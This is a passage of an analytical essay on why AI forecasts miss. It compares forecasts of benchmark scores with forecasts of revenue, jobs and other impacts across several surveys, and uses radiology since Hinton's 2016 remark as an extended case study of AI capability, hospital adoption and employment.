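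Only the economic questions come close to measuring impact. Computing power and research papers are inputs to AI development, so they come before the test score in the chain, and the target explanation doesn't apply to them. Some of the computing questions were about how much computation a dollar would buy on the best graphics processor, and others were about the combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Open Philanthropy notes in its analysis that some of the top machines have no graphics processors at all. Law firms could hand half their work to AI in a year when no new supercomputer opened. The economic questions included the market value of technology companies and the weight of information technology in the S&P 500 share index, which depend on interest rates and investors' moods as well as on AI.

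The forecasts that were too high missed by a wide margin. If forecasts are well calibrated, four outcomes fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles for every one below the 10th, but here more of the outcomes below the median fell below the 10th percentile than above it. A few shared shocks could cause misses like these, but Prieto saw no common reason for the largest ones. The forecasters were only roughly the same people throughout, since between about 25 and 100 of them answered each question. Most of the questions came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. An earlier set of Metaculus questions, from 2019 and 2020, showed no overall bias, but only 34 had resolved, too few to divide by subject.

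### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest's respondents forecast both AI benchmarks and real-world effects for 31 December 2025. The survey drew 421 people, mostly through social media and a newsletter, between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and half of them all expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Under the simplest form of the forecaster explanation, these bold forecasters should have overestimated everything.

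The last column of the table shows the actual rise as a percentage of the rise that the median respondent expected. A figure above 100% means that the median forecast put the rise later than it happened.

| Forecast target | Starting value given | Median forecast | Result | Actual rise ÷ expected rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
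| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 15% |

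The median forecast was nearly right on two benchmarks, late on two and early on one. Many respondents had expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to come close to the maximum because AI companies compete over it. Faulty problems in the benchmark may have held the score down, although Epoch AI thought this unlikely when it reviewed the results.

The forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly because of when the survey ran. In late December OpenAI announced its o3 model with a reported score of 24%, when the previous best was 2%. About a third of the respondents had already answered, and their median forecast for the end of 2025 was below 24%, so o3's reported score exceeded it a year early. The median forecast of those who answered after the announcement turned out somewhat too high. The two errors largely cancelled in the combined median. If the survey had closed in mid-December, it would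 have underestimated AI performance on this test.

### Revenue and the outdated starting figure

Respondents underestimated revenue by more than they did any benchmark score. They could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Epoch AI found that an average of 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained the result, compared with only 58% of the ranges for revenue. A simple target explanation predicts the reverse, because revenue is an impact target that depends on customers choosing and paying for a product. The forecaster explanation doesn't fit any better, because people this bold about AI should have overestimated revenue.

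Revenue may behave more like a record than an average, though, because a few keen customers can push the total up while most firms wait. If 5% of firms each spend $1 million on AI, the total is the same as if half of all firms each spend $100,000. The target explanation is therefore still compatible with this result if it covers only effects that require change in most firms, but then it doesn't apply to every impact target.

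The obvious objection is the outdated starting figure. By the end of 2024 OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together instead of the $4.7 billion in the survey. The total error splits neatly into two factors:

30.4/16 = (6.4/4.7) × (4.75/3.4), or 1.9 ≈ 1.36 × 1.4.

About half of the miss came from the outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The rest came from underestimating growth in 2025. The median respondent expected 3.4-fold growth, to $16 billion, but actual growth was 4.75-fold. With the right starting figure and the same expected growth, the forecast would have been $21.8 billion, still 28% too low.

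Even the first half is hard to blame entirely on the organisers. As Binksmith and colleagues show, the question listed the month of each revenue figure. OpenAI had gone from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, a 2.25-fold rise in eight months. Two more such periods lead to December 2025 and to

3.6 × 2.25 × 2.25 = $18.2 billion

for OpenAI alone, which is more than the median forecast for all three companies. The actual figure for OpenAI was around $20 billion. A respondent who extended the growth on the page would have come close. Most apparently treated the old figure as current or expected growth to slow, and many of the written explanations mention growth of two or three times a year.

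Another possible explanation is that people confused annualised revenue, which is December's revenue times twelve, with the total for the year. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly used the annualised figure and two used the yearly total, while the rest didn't make clear which they used. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made this mistake, but it didn't affect her forecast because, as she explains in Planned Obsolescence, she multiplied the starting figure by a growth rate, and that figure was already annualised.

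Cotra's entry is the clearest case of one person forecasting both benchmark scores and revenue. She overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and forecast revenue of $17 billion. She calls this "the reverse of the conventional wisdom", although she suspects she made the conventional mistake in earlier years, when she did not write her forecasts down.

Forecasters on Metaculus made similar errors. In February 2025, nine people answered Metaculus's *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues* (2025), with a median forecast of $18.2 billion. In November 2025, with only weeks to go, the forecasts on Metaculus's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* were $20.6 billion for revenue, 90% for SWE-bench Verified and 60% for FrontierMath. All three were wrong in the same directions as Cotra's forecasts tended to be, with scores too high and revenue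 too low. But few people took part, and some may not have updated their forecasts for months.

### Public concern and risk levels

The forecast of public concern was too high, but this may be only weak support for the target explanation. Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, and the median forecaster expected the share who name computers or technology to rise to 2%. In a poll of 1,000 people, that forecast was too high by about 14 people. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters just picked a small round number.

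The question also favoured forecasts that were too early, because the share started at about 0.4% and even a careless guess of 1% or 2% was almost certain to be too high. Voters can worry about AI before any firm reorganises, so the error doesn't show that respondents forgot the steps between a capability and its use. Those who forecast more than 5% are more interesting, because some of them expected AI to disrupt the job market during 2025 and alarm the public.

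Respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act on its own and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, although the weapons result is uncertain. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote the next month that they would be unable to resolve the weapons question, but the later analysis counts it as a yes. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category. These ratings are a company's judgments of what its models can do, so they belong somewhere between test scores and impacts.

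### Forecasts for 2026

The successor survey closed on 25 January 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. It covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work, and its results will not be known until the year ends.

Cotra published her own forecasts for 2026 and scored ten of them in Planned Obsolescence in August. They concern what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it, so they separate kinds of work better than the 2025 survey did. In each of five fields, she had chosen one task that she gave AI an 80% chance of managing by December and a harder one that she gave a 20% chance. AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics. Several systems had perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July, and AI had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open research questions. In organising events,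 AI was roughly on track. She was unsure whether an AI agent could arrange a child's birthday party from start to finish, and was sure that none could organise a wedding for 100 guests.

With the forecast target held fixed, one forecaster's forecasts were too late for well-specified work and about right for messy work. This difference fits the capability explanation. But that explanation also implies that forecasts of messy work should be too early, and hers were not, at least by August. She notes that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI, and that she relied heavily on AI models to help with the scoring.

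### The tournament that included climate technology

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a comparison outside AI. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about threats to humanity and about technologies that might affect them. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that participants debated each other over four stages and that the organisers rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. After months of debate, the participants are likely to share some mistakes, so their forecasts amount to far fewer than 169 independent opinions.

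The 38 questions with known answers included four about AI's performance, on three benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7% and domain experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI on these questions, but they overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

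The superforecasters were more cautious than the experts throughout. Their caution made them less accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, where it was slow. The type of forecaster affected the size of the errors, as the forecaster explanation requires, but their direction changed with the subject. This evidence is weaker for the experts, because the AI and climate experts were probably different people, while the superforecasters answered as one group.

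The target explanation could account for the contrast, because somebody has to finance, build and power a carbon-capture plant before it removes any carbon. If forecasters overlook these steps in climate technology too, their mistake is not specific to AI.

The explanation may not extend this far, because only two climate quantities are involved and high electricity costs could have held back both. The price of hydrogen also depends partly on how good the equipment is, so engineers may have made less progress than people expected. A fair test would have the same forecasters predict both the efficiency of the best hydrogen equipment in a laboratory and the amount of hydrogen sold. If the laboratory results beat the forecasts and the sales fell short, that would support the target explanation outside AI.

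The results also fit a simpler idea, that people expect everything to change at a moderate pace. If a forecaster assumes that every new technology will improve by 30% a year, her forecast will be too low for one that doubles and too high for one that improves by 2%, whatever was measured. AI companies' revenue fits this idea better than it fits the target explanation, because revenue grew fast and the forecasts were too low. But anything that beats its forecast has, by definition, grown faster than expected, so a fair test has to sort the quantities by how fast they were growing before the forecast.

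The tournament offers some support for paying more attention to past trends. Individual participants did no better than a formula that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. The formulas had an advantage, since many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The tournament doesn't yet allow a comparison between AI scores and AI's economic effects, because questions about employment and the software industry's share of the American economy don't come due until 2030.

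### The expert panel's programming forecast

In the survey that ended on 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast a score of 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro. GPT-5.2 soon scored 33%. The problem set will change, so later scores may be lower, but the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher.

With only 15 problems, luck could have contributed. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem will solve at least five about 5% of the time. If five such models take the test independently, there is a 22% chance that at least one will do so. The reader who pointed out the size of the set added that, before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The record therefore rose from one problem to five, but the number of problems that at least one model could solve rose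 only from three to five.

The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey also soon looked too cautious. It is too early to compare these errors with the panel's forecasts of impact. In the December survey, the median expert expected people with up to a year of experience to remain about 7% of new hires at large technology companies through 2040, down from 15% in 2023. The median expert also expected the capacity of very large data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030. If AI abilities continue to exceed the panel's forecasts and beginners' share of new hires stays near 7%, the panel will have underestimated how fast AI abilities would improve but correctly forecast an impact.

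### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly surpasses people. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compares the pace of events with the pace it had described in the scenario. If it expected a figure to rise by ten points and the figure rose by five, the pace was 50%. It estimates the overall pace at about 65%.

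That average depends on how the authors combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly as expected, so the authors averaged each category first to keep computing from dominating the result. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. These errors again run against the familiar pattern, since the scenario overestimated a test score and underestimated real-world impact. But it also correctly predicted that AI assistants for everyday errands would struggle to find users.

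The company's market value at first lagged behind the scenario, reaching $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. A few months after the grading, co-author Eli Lifland wrote in comments on a Second Thoughts essay that valuations were by then about on trend. The first grade was therefore not proof that impact forecasts predict events too early.

The lowest grade went to a productivity measure, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. The published pace was 17%, but Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the same comments that they had mostly changed their minds about the starting point. For example, they might first have believed that AI was making research 20% faster and predicted 40% by the end of the year, then later concluded that the true figures were 5% at the start and 25% at the end. The rise would be 20 points, as predicted, but measured from the original starting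 point it would be only five points, a quarter of the expected pace. The starting figure that was too high made Kokotajlo and Lifland look more optimistic than they were, whereas the AI Digest respondents looked more pessimistic about revenue growth than they were because their starting figure was too low.

Nobody can observe this speed-up directly, and the authors graded their own forecasts. They also gave their forecast of METR's time horizon two grades. The actual trend was at 104% of the pace predicted by a central version of their model, but 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. A critic could call the forecast accurate or much too early, depending on which version they use.

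### Comparing the five projects

The table gives the direction of the errors on test scores and on targets outside tests.

| Project | Test scores | Targets outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournament | Late | Economic indicators: no clear bias |
| Tournament of 2022 | Late | Climate technology: early<br>AI impacts: not yet known |
| AI Digest survey | Two late, two nearly right, one early | Revenue: late<br>Public concern: early |
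| Expert panel | Late so far | Not yet known |
| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified: early | OpenAI's revenue: slightly late<br>Market value: early, then about right |

A general tendency to boldness or caution can't fully explain these errors, because several of the groups erred in both directions. The type of forecaster still seems to matter for test scores. AI enthusiasts were about right on average in late 2024, while the broader expert panel a year later expected progress to come later than it did, as both groups in the 2022 tournament had. The enthusiasts may have learned from earlier surprises, or they may just have been optimistic in a year when optimistic forecasts of test scores were more accurate.

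The projects also provide little direct support for the target explanation. In the two projects where forecasts were late on test scores and early on other quantities, those other quantities were computing power, paper counts and climate technology. Forecasts of revenue, the only direct measure of what customers pay for AI, were late.

The evidence that the forecasters were late on revenue is also weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. The AI Digest survey, Cotra's entry, the small Metaculus group and the *AI 2027* grading all covered SWE-bench Verified and AI revenue in the same year, which was an unusual one for revenue. The sources are also not fully independent, because Lifland helped to write *AI 2027*, helped to design the survey and decided how the survey's questions resolved.

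AI Digest could learn more from its survey by subtracting each respondent's outcome percentile on revenue from their average outcome percentile on the five benchmarks. More than 100 people gave ranges from which an analyst could estimate both. If the difference were negative for most of them, it would mean that people as bold as Cotra and people much more cautious had made the same mistake in 2025. That result would not explain the famous early forecasts about jobs, because none of the resolved AI questions in the table was about employment.

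## Radiology

Radiology has ten years of data on employment. Since Hinton's remark in 2016, researchers have published test scores, hospital trials, counts of approved software, and figures on staffing and pay. Comparing these measures within one field avoids the differences between fields such as mathematics and law. The work being measured still varies, though, because spotting pneumonia on an X-ray is much simpler than doing a radiologist's whole job.

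### A forecast and a piece of advice

Hinton's remark made a claim about AI's ability, with a deadline of 2021 or at the latest 2026, and gave advice about training radiologists. Gans calls the claim a prediction and the advice a prescription. He recalls that the two AI researchers on stage with Hinton, Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, did not object.

The advice to stop training radiologists made sense only if hospitals were going to need far fewer of them over the following decades. An American doctor who started the four years of specialist training in 2016, and then did a fellowship of a year or two, was ready to practise around 2021 and may work into the 2050s. AI could become better at reading scans without greatly reducing the need for radiologists, if doctors ordered more scans or radiologists spent more time on other duties.

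Hinton has revised the forecast twice. In 2023 he said AI would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, according to The New Republic. In May 2025 he said that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. AuntMinnie reports that he now expects AI and a radiologist together to interpret most medical images. The new forecast keeps the radiologist, so it changes the predicted event as well as the date. It also fits poorly with his original advice, which assumed that hospitals would need fewer radiologists.

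Gans and his co-authors discussed the remark in a book they wrote after the conference. They named five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, including choosing which image to take, interpreting the software's output and overruling it. They left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill these roles. Their forecast contained no date or number, which made it much harder to get wrong than Hinton's. It has held up better, perhaps also because they had studied what radiologists do.

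### Test scores

The first prominent claim that AI had beaten radiologists came a year after Hinton's remark. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained a neural network on about 100,000 chest X-rays and compared it with four Stanford radiologists on 420 others. They scored each reader's pneumonia diagnoses with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

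Precision is the share of scans marked as pneumonia that show it, and recall is the share of scans showing pneumonia that the reader marks. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If 125 scans show pneumonia and a reader marks 100 scans, 50 of them correctly, the reader has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.44. CheXNet had an F1 of 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, although the best of them scored 0.442.

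No laboratory test established which patients had pneumonia. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared each reader's answers with those of the other readers, so the score measures agreement more than correctness. The radiologists also had no patient histories and no side views, though up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require a side view. Still, on this narrow task, AI reached the ability Hinton predicted well within his five years.

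Companies have since released models that detect hundreds of diseases and beat radiologists in benchmark tests, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. But the data behind such models usually leave out blurry images, odd angles and cases on which experts disagree, so the remaining scans are the ones that doctors already read best.

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025) used difficult cases instead. It presented 50 scans to radiologists, trainees and five general-purpose AI models, and asked for the single most specific diagnosis for each. The radiologists scored 83%, the trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Hinton's forecast was still far from true on this test nine years after he made it.

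These cases were hard but well specified, because each had one unambiguous answer that a reader could work out from the image alone. AI was still well behind. The capability explanation therefore has to allow for well-specified tasks that AI learns late, perhaps because developers had trained general-purpose models on few difficult scans.

Two months after the first results, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model scored 51% on the same cases, and averaged 57% over three runs with more reasoning. They wrote that progress in radiology was faster than many of them had expected. The scores are imprecise because there were only 50 cases, but a jump of more than 20 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

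A larger version followed in 2026, with 200 cases and 16 models. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, nearly matched the radiologists in accuracy. But the main score also depends on confidence. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists got 988.7 points out of 2,000, and the highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, got 758.

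Those 2,000 points work out to ten per case. A model that answers every case with full confidence and gets 120 right and 80 wrong scores (120 − 80) × 10 = 400. If it had answered "I don't know" on 60 of the 80 cases it got wrong, it would have scored (120 − 20) × 10 = 1,000, slightly more than the radiologists, with no more correct diagnoses. The Decoder reports that several models would have scored much better by answering less often. In the tenth year of Hinton's forecast, the best models came close to radiologists at naming a disease, but their confidence was a less reliable guide to whether they were right.

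Both versions of this exam test diagnosis from selected images. Radiologists also have to search through hundreds of images for something that may not be there. *ABRA* (2026) tests AI agents that operate the viewing software themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a perfect 1.00 at marking findings on the scan when it was given them, but 0.02 when it had to find them itself. All the agents scored close to zero at finding new lesions on follow-up scans, although they operated the software well. No regulator or hospital was involved, so the low scores reflect a lack of ability.

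Other failures come from missing information. In an example from the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), three general-purpose models misdiagnosed cancer that had spread to the lungs as pneumonia or COVID-19 from a chest X-ray alone. Given the patient's history as well, two of them identified the cancer, but GPT-5.4 still did not. Harrison.ai chose the example to promote the radiology model it sells, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. It does show that a hospital could fix some errors, but not all, by connecting a model to its records.

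### From the test to the hospital

A model that reads scans well at one hospital may be as much as 20 percentage points less accurate on scans from another, according to Works in Progress. If a tool catches 90% of pneumonias at the hospital where its developers trained it and 70% at another, the share it misses triples. Some of these drops come from avoidable mistakes in training, and others from differences in scanners and record-keeping. Among models whose developers reported the number of test sites in 2024, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital.

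Most of the software available in 2025 also did only one task on one kind of image, such as checking chest scans for lung nodules. To get help with a day's work, a radiologist would have needed dozens of models and had to know which to use for each scan. One radiologist described a tool that mistook surgical staples for bleeding. The software has started to become less narrow, and newer products, such as Harrison.ai's, draft a whole report for a radiologist to check and edit.

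Radiologists have used detection software longest in mammography, X-ray screening for breast cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, after trials in which radiologists did better with it than without. From 2001, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid radiologists $7 more for each mammogram they read with it. By 2010, they used it on about 74% of US mammograms.

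The software did not help, as Works in Progress recounts. A study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that clinics that adopted it performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. A review of the research found that the software led clinics to recall 10% more women without detecting more cancers. Having a second radiologist read each mammogram caught more cancers with slightly fewer recalls. In a 2004 experiment, specialists using the software found barely half of the cancers, while another group found 68% on the same films without it. Many of those using the software seemed to treat an unmarked area as safe. Medicare stopped paying extra for its use in 2018.

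This history fits neither explanation well. Institutions paid doctors to use the software rather than holding it back, so a forecaster who in 1998 expected wide use within twelve years would have been right. But the software also did well in trials, and part of what went wrong in clinics was how people reacted to it, which a test of the software alone would have missed.

Newer software has done much better. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard method or to one supported by AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. About 90% of the examinations in the AI group went to one reader and the rest to two, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.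 That is an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, or 45% fewer, close to the 44% reduction in reading work that the researchers measured.

The researchers then waited two years to see which cancers the screening had missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The researchers had decided beforehand to count AI as no worse if its rate was at most 20% higher. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was 0.65 to 1.18, just within that limit. The AI group's 12% lower rate could be due to chance. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that the screening caught, was clearly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups.

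Routine screening has produced similar results. In a German study of about 463,000 women, reviewed in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and screening without it found 5.7, with similar numbers of recalls. The study was not randomised, so some of the difference may come from which women and doctors used AI. However, *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for breast imaging, notes that AI alone outperforms radiologists in specially arranged reading studies but only matches them on consecutive women from real screening programmes.

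MASAI suggests that AI's impact on radiology depends on more than the software's capability. By 2021 the software was good enough to remove almost half of the reading work, yet a radiologist still read every mammogram. The final evidence took until 2026, largely because missed cancers need time to appear, and a better model could not have shortened that wait. But the remaining steps don't always take long. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* quotes the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, as saying that many Swedish regions have already started to use the method, and that starting mostly requires connecting the software to existing systems.

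The lower workload need not lead to fewer radiologists either. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a shortage of screening radiologists and new guidelines that extend screening to younger and older women. Suppose a programme that screens women from 50 to 69 extends it to everyone from 40 to 74. It then covers 35 years of age instead of 20. If equal numbers attend at each age and AI cuts the reading work per woman by 44%, the total is

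(35 ÷ 20) × 0.56 = 0.98

of what it was, so the programme needs almost as many radiologists as before.

### Products, use and employment

The number of approved AI products for radiology grew quickly, from roughly 760 in late 2024 to roughly 1,050 in early 2026. In late 2024 the FDA had approved nearly 1,000 medical devices that use AI, at least 76% of them for radiology, according to The New Republic. By early 2026 the total was about 1,400, with about three quarters for radiology, according to Assodigitale's *L'IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026). But the count is a poor guide to what AI does in hospitals, because stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer accounted for about 60% of the models in 2025 and only a minority of the scans.

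In 2016 Hinton questioned whether to train radiologists. Works in Progress cites an estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all in 2024. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun testing or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success. Use has probably spread since. In September 2026 Wu (2026) wrote in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that radiologists increasingly read scans alongside AI, and asked how their training should change.

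The employment figures do not support Hinton's advice. Most of those in the table come from *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

| Measure, United States | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Active radiologists | About 10% more than ten years earlier | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Training posts offered, 2025 | 1,208, a record, up 4% in a year | Works in Progress |
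| Advertised jobs, May 2026 | 7,469, including 1,470 open for more than 60 days | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Average pay, 2025 | $520,000 or $571,000, depending on the survey | Works in Progress; Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Caseload, 2018 to early 2025 | Up 25% | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

The number of radiologists is the weakest evidence of the five. Training takes so long, and hospitals offer so few places, that demand could fall for years before the profession shrank. Lower demand should show up sooner in pay and vacancies. Pay rose by more than 48% between 2015 and 2025, by the lower estimate. Some of that was general inflation, but it gives no sign that demand was falling. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists reports a 32% shortfall of senior radiologists, according to the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*.

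In November 2026, near the end of the ten years, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) described radiologists as still in demand. However, the shortage of 600 people in its headline is of the technologists who take the scans, and nobody had proposed to stop training technologists.

Forecasts like Hinton's may have added to the shortage. The New Republic's writer, a trainee radiologist, knew a few people who chose other careers because of them. If many others did the same, the forecasts were wrong partly because people believed them. The record number of training posts doesn't settle this, because it counts the places offered and not the people who were deterred. But the specialty remains among the most competitive in American medicine, so the effect was probably small.

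### How much time AI could save

A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent 36% of their working time interpreting images. They spent the rest on supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and other duties. If AI halved the reading time, the bottleneck formula gives

1 − 0.36 + 0.36/2 = 0.82,

a saving of 18%. Even instant reading would save only 36%.

A reader of Works in Progress objected that this average describes hardly any radiologists. It includes time for meals, teaching and procedures such as guiding a tube into a blood vessel, which many radiologists don't perform. In the study, conversations with colleagues took up 17.8% of the day. For a radiologist who only read scans and discussed them, reading would take 36.4 ÷ (36.4 + 17.8), or 67% of the time, and halving the reading time would save 34%.

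The choice between these figures matters once demand grows. Suppose the number of scans rises by 25%, as American caseloads did between 2018 and early 2025, and the other duties grow in proportion. With an 18% saving, hospitals need 1.25 × 0.82 = 1.03 times the original hours, so employment rises slightly. With a 34% saving, they need 1.25 × 0.66 = 0.83 times the hours, so employment falls by about a sixth. A forecaster who knew how much AI would speed up reading could still get the direction of employment wrong by misjudging how radiologists divide their time.

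AI has probably not halved reading time in most hospitals. Jeff Chang, a former radiologist whose company sells software that writes the conclusions of reports, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it saves close to an hour a shift. In Spain, the radiologist Álvaro Palazón thinks AI creates more work than it saves, according to Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*. He gives the example of software that mistakes nipples on chest X-rays for possible tumours, which can lead doctors to order further tests.

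Faster reading can also increase demand. When a Vancouver hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year, Works in Progress reports. In hospitals that made the change, results that had taken about three days came back in a day and a half. Doctors started ordering scans that the wait had once made pointless. Between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%, and no radiologists lost their jobs.

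Ageing populations and better scanners also raised demand, so speed doesn't account for the whole increase. But if demand responds even partly to speed, better AI may never reduce employment. Hinton's advice would then have been wrong about the direction of the change as well as its timing.

### Approval, payment and liability

An American hospital that wanted to replace its radiologists with software would face obstacles that test scores don't measure. Most approved products assist a doctor, who reads the scan and signs the report. The maker of such a product only has to show that it performs as well as tools already on the market. To sell software that works alone, the maker must also prove that it will reject blurry scans, scans from unfamiliar scanners and any others it can't read reliably. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few products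 to have met that standard, and it is approved only for adults not already diagnosed with such damage and for images of sufficient quality. A company that retrains its model has to seek approval again.

Payment rules are another obstacle, because Medicare and Medicaid (the public insurer for Americans on low incomes) pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Ángel Morales, a Spanish radiologist, told Xataka that the European Union's AI law also requires a radiologist to supervise diagnostic AI.

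Private insurers are wary as well. Some malpractice policies now cover only diagnoses that a physician has reviewed, and one insurer sells an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers could have good reason for this even if AI made no more mistakes than people. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance a year of a very expensive error. If the errors are independent, the insurer expects one claim a year and will get more than five claims in a year less than once in a thousand years. If all the hospitals use the same software, and it has a 1% chance a year of failing everywhere at once, the insurer still expects one claim a year, but in one year out of a hundred it will get 100 claims, which could bankrupt it.

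These obstacles fit the target explanation because they would remain even if a model passed every test. They are still partly related to ability, since regulators require software to recognise its own limits, and the 2026 version of Radiology's Last Exam showed that leading models do this badly. If models learned to refer doubtful scans to a doctor, approval would become easier, but payment rules and the risk of simultaneous errors would still be obstacles.

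### How far the case separates the explanations

Hinton's forecast was further off for outcomes that were less like a test. CheXNet beat the average radiologist at a narrow task within a year. By the tenth year, general-purpose models had nearly, but not quite, matched radiologists on hard images. About half of radiologists were using some AI by 2024, and the profession grew. Hinton made the whole forecast at one time, so differences between forecasters can't explain why he was much more wrong about jobs than about the narrow task.

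The target explanation predicts this pattern, but so does the capability explanation, because each step also added messier work. Detecting pneumonia requires one answer, a full report requires a search for anything abnormal, and the job also includes conversations with patients and colleagues. Separating the two explanations requires a task that stays the same from the test to the clinic. Screening mammography comes closest, since radiologists answer the same question about similar images each time. AI became able to do this task, but the work still required a radiologist. This is the best evidence for the target explanation in radiology, but it concerns only a small part of what radiologists do.

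The reason the forecast for radiology as a whole was wrong probably depends on the date. In 2021 missing abilities were enough to make it wrong, because no system could read the full range of scans that a radiologist sees. Hospitals would have needed radiologists even without regulators or insurers. By 2026 the gap between AI and radiologists on single images was small, so rules, payment and growing demand accounted for more of the forecast's error. AI still failed at searching whole scans, which suggests that ability still mattered too.

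Countries with few radiologists could provide a better test. Rajpurkar and colleagues cite an estimate that two thirds of the world's population lacks access to radiology diagnostics. A clinic with a scanner but nobody to read its images has no radiologist's job to protect and little to lose by trying software. If such clinics let AI read scans unsupervised while American hospitals with the same software do not, institutions would explain the difference. If the clinics try the software and give up because it misses too much, the software would be at fault.

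### From radiology to other jobs

Gans compares radiologists to the canary that miners took underground to detect gas. If the bird died, something else might have killed it, but if it lived, the air was safe. Radiology looked like one of the jobs most exposed to AI, so its survival makes him more confident that other jobs will survive too.

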